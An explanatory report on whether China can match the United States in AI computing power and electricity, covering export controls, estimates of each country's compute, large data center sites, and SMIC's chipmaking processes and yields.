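# Can China match the United States in AI computing power and electricity?

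## What is the case that China could outbuild the United States in AI?

AI needs specialized processors and the electricity to run them. The United States leads in processors and China in electricity. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China generated nearly 9,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, about double American output, according to International Energy Agency figures in Quartz's *Experts warn U.S. grid limits could hand AI advantage to China*. China lacks processors partly because Washington has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to it. The question is whether China can build enough to overcome those restrictions.

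The best-known argument that China could outbuild the United States in AI comes from Situational Awareness, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" responds to readers who thought export controls had already left China unable to compete. Aschenbrenner wrote that if China's leaders decided to compete for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do), they had a clear path, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms."

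He cared about the size of the American lead because he expected a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to decide the military balance, and because he thought a two-year lead would give a country time to slow down for safety, which a two-month lead would not. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, however, argues that caution would affect the race too little to matter.

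Aschenbrenner called it "quite plausible" that China would outbuild the United States on the largest training clusters, the groups of chips that train a single model. He did not predict that China would own more total compute (the calculating capacity of AI chips), so his claim is narrower than the versions now in circulation. He also expected Western laboratories to keep an advantage in algorithms equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, unless China stole their methods.

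### What an AI chip is made of

An AI chip has one or two large logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with smaller stacks of memory dies along the edges. These stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data and feed it to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. Both parts sit on a sheet of silicon whose thousands of fine wires connect them. Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. A manufacturer that runs out of either part cannot finish chips, however much of the other it has. The part in short supply is called the binding constraint because it limits total output, and more of anything else adds little.

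Chip manufacturers improve their methods in generations called process nodes, such as "7 nm" and "3 nm". A newer node packs more transistors into the same area, so each die can do more calculations. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China cannot buy. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Its best process in mass production has about half the transistor density of the process that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, uses for Nvidia's newest chips. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a flaw.

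One AI chip can do the work of several others, so analysts compare chips using the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. In the median estimates from Epoch AI's study, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia makes 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Nvidia's lead is therefore about fourfold in chips and roughly 25-fold in compute. The H100e ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates what Huawei's chips deliver in use.

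Those figures measure the compute that each company adds in a year, rather than the total that already exists. In an October 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute sold worldwide each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth continues at that rate, the most recent year's sales will account for around 60% of all the compute ever sold. A country that fell behind in total compute could therefore recover within a few years if its annual additions caught up with the leader's.

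Installed capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most power that plants can deliver at one moment. Generation, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the electricity they produce over a period. A one-gigawatt plant running nonstop would generate 8.76 TWh in a year, while a solar farm of the same capacity generates a fraction of that because it produces no power at night. The difference matters for China, which has nearly four times as much solar power in operation as the United States, according to Fortune (2026). In a data center, IT power is the share of electricity that reaches the computers, and the rest goes to cooling and losses.

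### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner concluded that "7nm is enough" for AI chips because most of their progress had come from better design, which China could copy or steal. Huawei had already released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, which Brookings describes as Huawei's recovery from the American embargo. Nvidia's A100, a capable AI chip from 2020, was also a 7 nm product.

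A footnote in *Situational Awareness* estimates the cost of staying at that node. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. The H100 was perhaps three times as fast and cost $20,000 to $25,000. By those figures, the H100 provided 2.0 to 2.6 times as much computing power per dollar, which the essay gives as "~2-3x". *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compared the same two chips and found no difference in performance per dollar, mainly because it used the H100's original retail price of $44,000. Either way, the penalty was modest in that generation. It has since grown. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's advantage per dollar at about 3.4 times in 2026, assuming a price of $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip.

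Aschenbrenner thought China could afford such a penalty because chip manufacturing is a small part of what a data center costs. He put the cost of making an Nvidia chip, including memory and packaging, at under 20% of its selling price, and chips at 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center. Manufacturing is then at most 12% of the total, and tripling its cost would make the data center up to about 24% more expensive. He added that China could bear even chips ten times as expensive without hugely raising the total. That holds if only the logic dies cost ten times as much, since he put those below 5% of the chip's price. If memory and packaging also rose tenfold, the cost of the data center could roughly double.

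These arguments concern cost, but money can buy more chips only if someone has the machines and memory to make them. Aschenbrenner called the quantity of 7 nm chips that China could produce "a critical open question", noted the debate over SMIC's yield, and pointed out that Huawei still depended on foreign HBM. But he thought China could import ordinary chips and use all its 7 nm production for AI. He gave this "at least a very reasonable chance" of working at large scale within a few years.

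Aschenbrenner (2024) foresees a single training cluster that costs a trillion dollars and draws 100 GW, about 8% of the total American capacity of 1,251 GW reported in OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). He argues that at that scale the binding constraint would be industrial mobilization, above all for power. China, he writes, has built roughly as much capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American projects can spend a decade in permitting and environmental review. He still thinks the United States could build enough power, and elsewhere in the essay he expects American electricity production to grow by tens of percent, with great effort.

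### The export controls

Aschenbrenner wrote twenty months after the first broad US controls on AI chips. The US has changed those controls several times since introducing them, sometimes loosening them. Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing slower chips for China, the H800 and later the H20, that fell just under the legal thresholds. Washington tightened the thresholds in October 2023, which stopped the H800. In 2025 it blocked the H20 and then allowed it again, and the Washington Examiner reports that the US government gets a 15% cut of the renewed sales.

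Most of the dates below come from three sources. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, covers the controls on chips and memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute describes chip policy under President Trump. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the newest rule in a client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

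| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better | McGuire |
| December 2024 | The US adds HBM to the controls | McGuire |
| April 2025 | The US requires a license for the H20, which freezes Chinese orders | Blablová and Rahman; Feith |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces that it will receive licenses to resume H20 sales | Blablová and Rahman |
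| December 8, 2025 | The US announces that it will approve sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20 | McGuire |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, and for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers | Morrison Foerster |

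Under earlier rules, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a third country. The November 2026 rule closes that gap, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for the change. Separate restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit what China can manufacture for itself. Those restrictions matter more to the argument that China could outbuild the United States than any decision about a particular Nvidia chip.

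### Five premises

The case that China could overtake the United States in this way depends on five claims:

1. Power, more than chips, comes to limit how much AI compute a country can run.
2. China adds power faster than the United States does.
3. China can make adequate AI chips in large numbers.
4. More chips and more electricity make up for the weakness of each chip.
5. All of this happens soon enough to matter.

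If power is the limit, American companies should have chips that they cannot plug in, and some report that they do. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in autumn 2025 that it was more accurate to speak of a shortage of power than of chips (Ma, 2025). Elon Musk has warned that American companies could soon be producing more chips than they can turn on (Rogelberg, 2026). Counts of idle chips, or of data centers that opened late because they lacked a grid connection, would be better evidence. The modest size of AI's demand so far counts against the warnings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts it at tens of gigawatts worldwide, while the United States alone has more than 1,200 GW of capacity.

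The argument also works only if power, rather than chips, is the limit in both countries. But Ma's own reading is that the United States lacks power, while China lacks efficient chips to turn its power into compute. A shortage of electricity in Texas slows American growth, but it helps China catch up only if Chinese data centers have chips to run.

Few people dispute that China adds generating capacity faster than the United States. China added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, according to an October 2025 letter to the White House science office from Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. OpenAI had an interest in the matter, since Lehane also described nearly 7 GW of the company's own planned data centers and asked for faster permits. China then added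 543 GW in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). That makes 972 GW in two years, more than three-quarters of all American capacity, so the pace that impressed Aschenbrenner in 2024 has since risen severalfold. These capacity figures don't show how much electricity the new plants generate, how steadily they generate it, or whether it reaches the places where companies build data centers.

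The dispute is mostly about chips. In a January 2026 podcast, Musk said that China will "figure out the chips" and, on current trends, "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", according to Business Insider text reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026). Epoch AI instead expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and not to close the gap this decade. McGuire reached a similar result even after assuming that Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025. He put Huawei's compute at about 5% of Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027.

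Counts of working dies, HBM stacks and finished chips would settle the question, but outsiders can only estimate them. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips, which the US Commerce Department forecast in June 2025, to 800,000, which Epoch AI estimated later. Even if Huawei made four times as much compute as estimated, it would still be far behind a company that makes 25 times the estimate.

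Later discoveries also weakened the evidence that Aschenbrenner had in 2024. He took the Ascend 910B as proof of what SMIC could do. Reverse engineering then found that dies inside the 910B matched those TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese firm. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than two million such dies to shell companies acting for Huawei. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C chips. The phone processor still shows that SMIC could work at 7 nm, but it is much weaker evidence that SMIC could supply large AI dies by the million.

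China could try to make up for weaker chips by building more of everything. Whether that works depends on how much useful work a large cluster of weaker chips does and how much electricity it takes. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 MW of IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, but its share of servers and networking adds a good deal, so the Huawei site needs more power for the same computing capacity, but less than three times as much. China can supply that extra power because it adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

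However, the extra electricity is easier for China to supply than the extra chips. If each chip has half the performance, twice as many are needed, and each one needs its own logic dies and memory. Substituting quantity for quality therefore works only for a country that can already produce chips in volume, and otherwise it worsens the shortage of parts. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei raised its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much compute as Nvidia.

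In the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner put the arrival of AGI at around 2027, with a question mark, and expected large-scale Chinese chip production "in a few years". Those dates barely overlap, and on Epoch AI's figures for 2026, the chips have not come in time for AGI in 2027. Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, but a good record on energy trends is not evidence for its guess about Chinese factories.

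China's case is stronger if AGI arrives later, because few analysts think export controls can hold China back permanently. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which supports the controls, concludes that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. If the decisive years come before 2030, most of the chips that matter will come from factories already built or under construction, and TSMC owns nearly all of the advanced factories. If those years come well after 2030, China has time to develop its own lithography machines and memory, and it would then have chips to use the electricity its power plants can supply.

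## How much AI compute does each country have?

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, counting chips by location. According to figures Epoch AI published in October 2026, the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, including the chips China makes for itself. The other 18% is in the rest of the world, and Chinese companies rent some of it.

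ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, cites an Epoch AI figure of 20 million H100e for the world total. Based on their shares, the United States would have had about 14 million H100e at that point and China about 2 million.

Both stocks have grown a lot since then. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone, 23 million H100e, exceeds that world total. Google also develops its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. Nvidia's output and those two quarters of TPUs come to about 26 million H100e. To keep a 10% share of the stock, China would have to add at least 2.6 million in 2026, and Huawei will supply only about a third of that. The rest would have to come from smaller Chinese designers and from American-designed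 chips, so China's share may well be falling.

### From customs records to national shares

TSMC makes most AI chips at its factories in Taiwan. Other companies then build them into servers, often in a different country, and customs officers record the shipments. Epoch AI uses these records to estimate where the chips ended up. It adds data on domestic production, because Huawei chips that stay in China don't appear in import records.

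Customs statistics classify goods by type, so a chip inside a server counts as part of the server. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that around $50 billion of net American chip imports arrive inside other goods. The customs code for servers also covers servers without AI chips, so analysts have to use price to tell the two apart. In *No Red Flags* (2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman found that servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian customs records averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much.

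Two countries can also record the same shipment differently. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. If a Taiwanese server goes to China via Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues explain that this is why China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Other mismatches are harder to explain without wrongdoing. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

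Chips can also be re-exported after they arrive. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the restricted chips that reach China. If they are right, some of the compute that import records attribute to the United States is now in China.

Leaving out some chip designers matters less. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership cover Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so they omit every Chinese designer except Huawei. If the customs estimate has the same gap, the effect is small. ChinaTalk counted nine smaller Chinese designers, including the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu, and their combined output to date was about 200,000 H100e, or 1% of the world total ChinaTalk used.

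### Counting China's chips by channel

ChinaTalk took a different approach and tried to count every chip that Chinese companies have bought, made, smuggled or rented.

| Channel | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
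| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The numbers for legal purchases and Chinese-designed chips come largely from company reports and sales data. Those for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations, which draw each uncertain input at random from a plausible range many thousands of times and add up the results. For rented chips, the simulation starts from known projects, such as a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and scales up their total to account for undiscovered ones. New evidence can change these estimates substantially. When US prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro in a $2.6 billion smuggling case, the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

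The low and high ends of the total are roughly the sums of the individual low and high ends. That range would be too wide if the four errors were independent, since they would partly cancel. A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked backward from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging because the two writers compared notes only afterward, but the first writer would still be "shocked" if the number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

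ChinaTalk and Epoch AI closely agree on how much compute is in China. In ChinaTalk's estimate, the three channels that put chips in China add up to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total of 20 million, compared with Epoch AI's 10%. ChinaTalk's full estimate is higher, at 2.8 million H100e or 14%, because it also counts compute that Chinese companies use outside China, which makes up more than a third of its estimate.

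Rented chips belong in the count when measuring what Chinese laboratories can do today. They should be left out when measuring what Beijing could still rely on if relations broke down, since the November 2026 rule on remote access already threatens them. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips help with large-scale training, because data takes time to travel long distances. A commenter on the article replied that this delay should not prevent training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The commenter seems right, since the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data center.

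Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of all the compute in China. Leaving them out of the count would put China's share closer to 7% than 10%.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, because the five companies run some of their chips abroad and other American companies also own many chips. Ownership also does not show who uses the chips, since most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

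Older estimates gave China a larger share. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, November 2025) cited Epoch AI for shares of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China, and the think tank RAND for an American lead of up to tenfold in high-performance clusters. The older shares probably came from Epoch AI's list of large AI clusters, which includes only clusters found in public sources. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. The list also misses American clusters, so it could overstate or understate China's share. An estimate based on shipments doesn't depend on finding each cluster. The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% is therefore mostly due to a change of method, and is only weak evidence that China lost ground during the year.

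All of these figures measure peak arithmetic speed, which undervalues some of China's chips. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's slowed-down H20 chips. Each has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100e. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, and memory often matters more than arithmetic for inference, which is when a trained model answers users. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for this task. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

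If China's figure is raised, the United States' figure should be too. Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance that includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips gain the most under this index, and most of them went to the United States. A memory-based comparison might well show a wider gap than H100e does.

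### China's official exaflops

Chinese officials report compute in exaflops, each a billion billion calculations per second. Tao gives the official total as 788 exaflops in June 2025, and a commenter on ChinaTalk's article linked to a government speech that put it at 1,590 by the end of that year. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaflops for 2030.

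These totals cannot be compared directly with H100e figures because they are based on numbers of different sizes, and a chip does more calculations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half that on 16-bit numbers, and 67 trillion on standard 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk convert chips to H100e using their 8-bit speeds, but Tao's 788 exaflops are 16-bit. The national target for 2025, which *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives as 300 exaflops, is 32-bit.

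A total of 1,590 exaflops would equal 0.8 million H100s if measured at 8 bits, 1.6 million at 16 bits and 24 million at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure is more than the whole world had at the time. The 16-bit figure is the most plausible, and it is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

Even so, the official series is hard to trust as a measure of growth. It doubled in six months, although the research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that increase was real, China installed about 800,000 H100e in half a year, nearly half of the total ChinaTalk found in the country. Officials may instead have changed what they count. They also don't list the chips behind the totals, so outsiders cannot convert each chip model to H100e or check how many machines are running.

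If the 2030 target also refers to 16-bit performance, it equals about 10 million H100 equivalents, less than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026.

### Spending and data center capacity

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made capital investments of $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study. That was more than twice the level of a year earlier, and for the first time on record all three companies spent more cash than they brought in. The total excludes ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok, which SemiAnalysis believes spends more than any of the three. The government's plan is larger, at $532 billion over five years, or about $106 billion a year, according to Hart.

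Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the capital cost of one US site, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, rose from $18.6 billion in early April 2026 to $35.8 billion in mid-June. That increase of $17.2 billion in ten weeks is nearly as much as the three Chinese companies invested in a quarter, and not all of their investment was for AI.

Colossus 2 is only the second-largest site by electric power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts it at 946 MW of IT power in November, behind the 1,037 MW site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and ahead of OpenAI's 824 MW site in Abilene, Texas. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, the three sites together would have cost about $106 billion, as much as a full year of spending under the Chinese plan. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since Amazon uses its own, cheaper chips.

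Compute also seems to cost more in China. Epoch AI's estimates imply a cost of $79,000 per H100e for Huawei's data center in Horinger and $32,000 for Colossus 2. But these costs are modeled, and both come to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI used similar assumptions for both data centers. Everlyn and colleagues say that the West cannot build data centers as cheaply as China can, so the real difference may be smaller.

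China's spending on buildings has given it a lot of data center capacity. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 GW in China and 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. They mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, and note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Their figures include all data centers, many of which would need new cooling and wiring to hold AI servers. Still, China has over 40% as much data center capacity as the United States but only about a seventh as much AI compute. High vacancy rates in Chinese data centers also suggest that China is short of chips rather than buildings.

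### The largest sites

| | Huawei Horinger | Sugon 8000 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Inner Mongolia | Zhengzhou, Henan | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Chips | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | 100,000 Chinese chips of undisclosed type | About 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | Undisclosed | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | Undisclosed | 946 MW |
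| Source | Cottier and Bye; Epoch AI | Li | Epoch AI |

Huawei does not publish the computing power of its Horinger site, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated it from satellite images. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building. They identified the type, size and number of the cooling units, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw.

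The pictures show three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern group because it has far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers need more cooling because their power density is over ten times that of average servers. That left four buildings with room for 286 MW. Water vapor above a cooling tower is a sign that a building is running. So are turning fans, which leave colored ghost images because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026.

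To get from power to compute, Epoch AI used Huawei's estimated chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. To allow for empty racks, its page on the site multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the area. This is the main reason it estimates that the three buildings draw only 170 MW. These assumptions make the compute estimate imprecise, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer because SpaceX disclosed chip counts when it filed to go public.

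Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times the compute of Horinger, or eight times if Horinger is at the top of its range. It also uses less power for the same compute, about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e compared with 2.1 at Horinger.

The gap can also be measured in time. Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centers to date starts in August 2024 with a Google site of about 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026. The national shares imply a similar delay. World compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A sevenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth at that pace, or about 26 months at the slower pace of recent chip sales.

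Horinger has also grown more slowly than Colossus 2. Huawei cleared the land in October 2023 and needed almost three years to reach 81,000 H100e, while Colossus 2, which used an existing building, passed 1.1 million less than 16 months after work began. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under a year, so a shortage of chips could explain the difference, though satellite pictures cannot confirm it. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, a year after Colossus 2 should pass 1.8 million.

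Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found two others that probably match or slightly exceed it: Huawei's in Wuhu and one in Ulanqab run by the data center company VNET. None of the sites they examined comes close to the largest American sites.

The computing power of the Sugon 8000 cluster in Zhengzhou is harder to estimate from its chip count because Chinese chips vary so much in speed. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, a report for the state-run Global Times, describes it as China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips. It had been running for more than a month by late August 2026. Sugon has close ties to the chip designer Hygon, whose chips to date average 0.17 H100e each in ChinaTalk's count. The cluster would have about 17,000 H100e with chips like those, or about 76,000, slightly less than Horinger,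 with chips as fast as Huawei's 910C.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, reportedly plans a new data center in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to Hart. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies that each chip is worth about half an H100e. DeepSeek's site would then have just under 80,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger has now.

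## How many AI processors can SMIC make without the most advanced equipment?

SMIC could probably make several million AI chips a year if it made nothing else. Huawei needs SMIC dies for only about a million chips in 2026, because memory runs short before logic dies do and because some of Huawei's chips still contain dies from TSMC. SMIC's maximum output depends on how many wafers it processes and how many working dies it gets from each. A wafer is a 300 mm disc of silicon on which a factory builds dozens or hundreds of dies.

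### Printing fine lines with older machines

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the layer below. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. SMIC's DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV, and the longer wavelength limits how close together they can print lines. One DUV exposure can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart, measured center to center, but the finest wires in SMIC's newest process are 32.5 nm apart.

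Chipmakers get past that limit with multi-patterning. The simplest form exposes the same layer two or more times with different masks, so that later lines fall between earlier ones. For its tightest layers, SMIC appears to use a method that multiplies the lines after a single exposure. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. This leaves two strips of film for each line, which halves the spacing, and a second round halves it again. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor for SemiAnalysis and inferred, in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart and ends up with transistor parts 32 nm apart. Further exposures cut the long lines into the pieces that the circuit needs.

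Each extra mask must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers, and each extra step can add a flaw. Ahmad and Wagner saw traces of this in the finished chip, whose finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide. TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV, reaches nearly the same density with its finest wires about 40 nm apart, a spacing that needs only double patterning. Extra exposures also take up machine time, so a factory with a fixed number of lithography machines finishes fewer wafers.

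JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. TSMC takes about three months on similar processes. The estimate includes packaging, so lithography explains only part of the delay. A wafer that SMIC starts in May becomes a chip in January, so most of the capacity SMIC adds during 2026 can't produce finished chips until 2027. SMIC's engineers also wait longer to learn whether a change has improved the finished product.

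### N+2 and N+3

SMIC makes AI chips on two processes, N+2 and its denser successor, N+3. N+2 first appeared in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes N+2 as reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | Huawei phone chips from 2023 |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Budget phone chips |
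| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Kirin 9030 phone chip, Ascend 950 |
| TSMC N5 | about 138 | Huawei's last phone chip from TSMC, in 2020 |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Nvidia's Rubin |

The figures for N6 and N+3 come from Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, and the N3P figure comes from Epoch AI. Ahmad and Wagner also found that N+3's basic circuit cells are 9.5% smaller than N+2's in each direction, which implies a figure of about 93 million for N+2.

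N+3 is 18% less dense than TSMC's N5, although some press reports call it a 5 nm-class process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), an earlier teardown of the same phone chip, also found that N+3 fell well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Huawei's 2025 flagship phone therefore has a less dense processor than its 2020 flagship. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match N5, but only by using quadruple patterning on more layers.

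Density also doesn't measure power consumption. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Much of that gap comes from Apple's designs, so the comparison overstates SMIC's disadvantage, but chips made with TSMC's newer processes also do more work per watt.

### From wafers to working dies

Larger dies have lower yields, and fewer of them fit on a wafer. Two standard approximations capture both effects. For a wafer of diameter d and dies of area A, the number of whole dies is about

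πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. If flaws fall at random with an average density D, the share of dies without any is about

e^(−DA)

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. A wafer has enough area for 106 dies of this size, but 26 are lost at the edge, leaving 80. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of those, or 21 dies, would work. For the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced each die to about 400 mm². A wafer holds 143 of these smaller dies, and at the same defect rate 45% of them, or 64, would work.

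Since both chips use two dies, a wafer produces 10 or 11 Ascend 910Cs or 32 Ascend 950s. Each 950 provides only about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.77 for the 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about 16 H100e in total, compared with 8 for a wafer of 910Cs. Nearly all of that gain comes from higher yield, which Epoch AI considers the likely reason for the smaller dies.

This comparison assumes the same defect density for both chips, which probably favors the 950. The 950 uses N+3, and the research firm TrendForce describes the older N+2 as the most stable and best-yielding advanced process in China. But a wafer of 950s would deliver less compute than a wafer of 910Cs only if N+3 had more than 0.37 defects per square centimeter, almost twice the density assumed here.

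Good dies per wafer fall much faster for large dies than for small ones:

| Defects per cm² | Kirin 9030 phone chip (140 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) | Ascend 910C die (665 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 390 | 96 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 339 | 64 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 223 | 19 | 3 |

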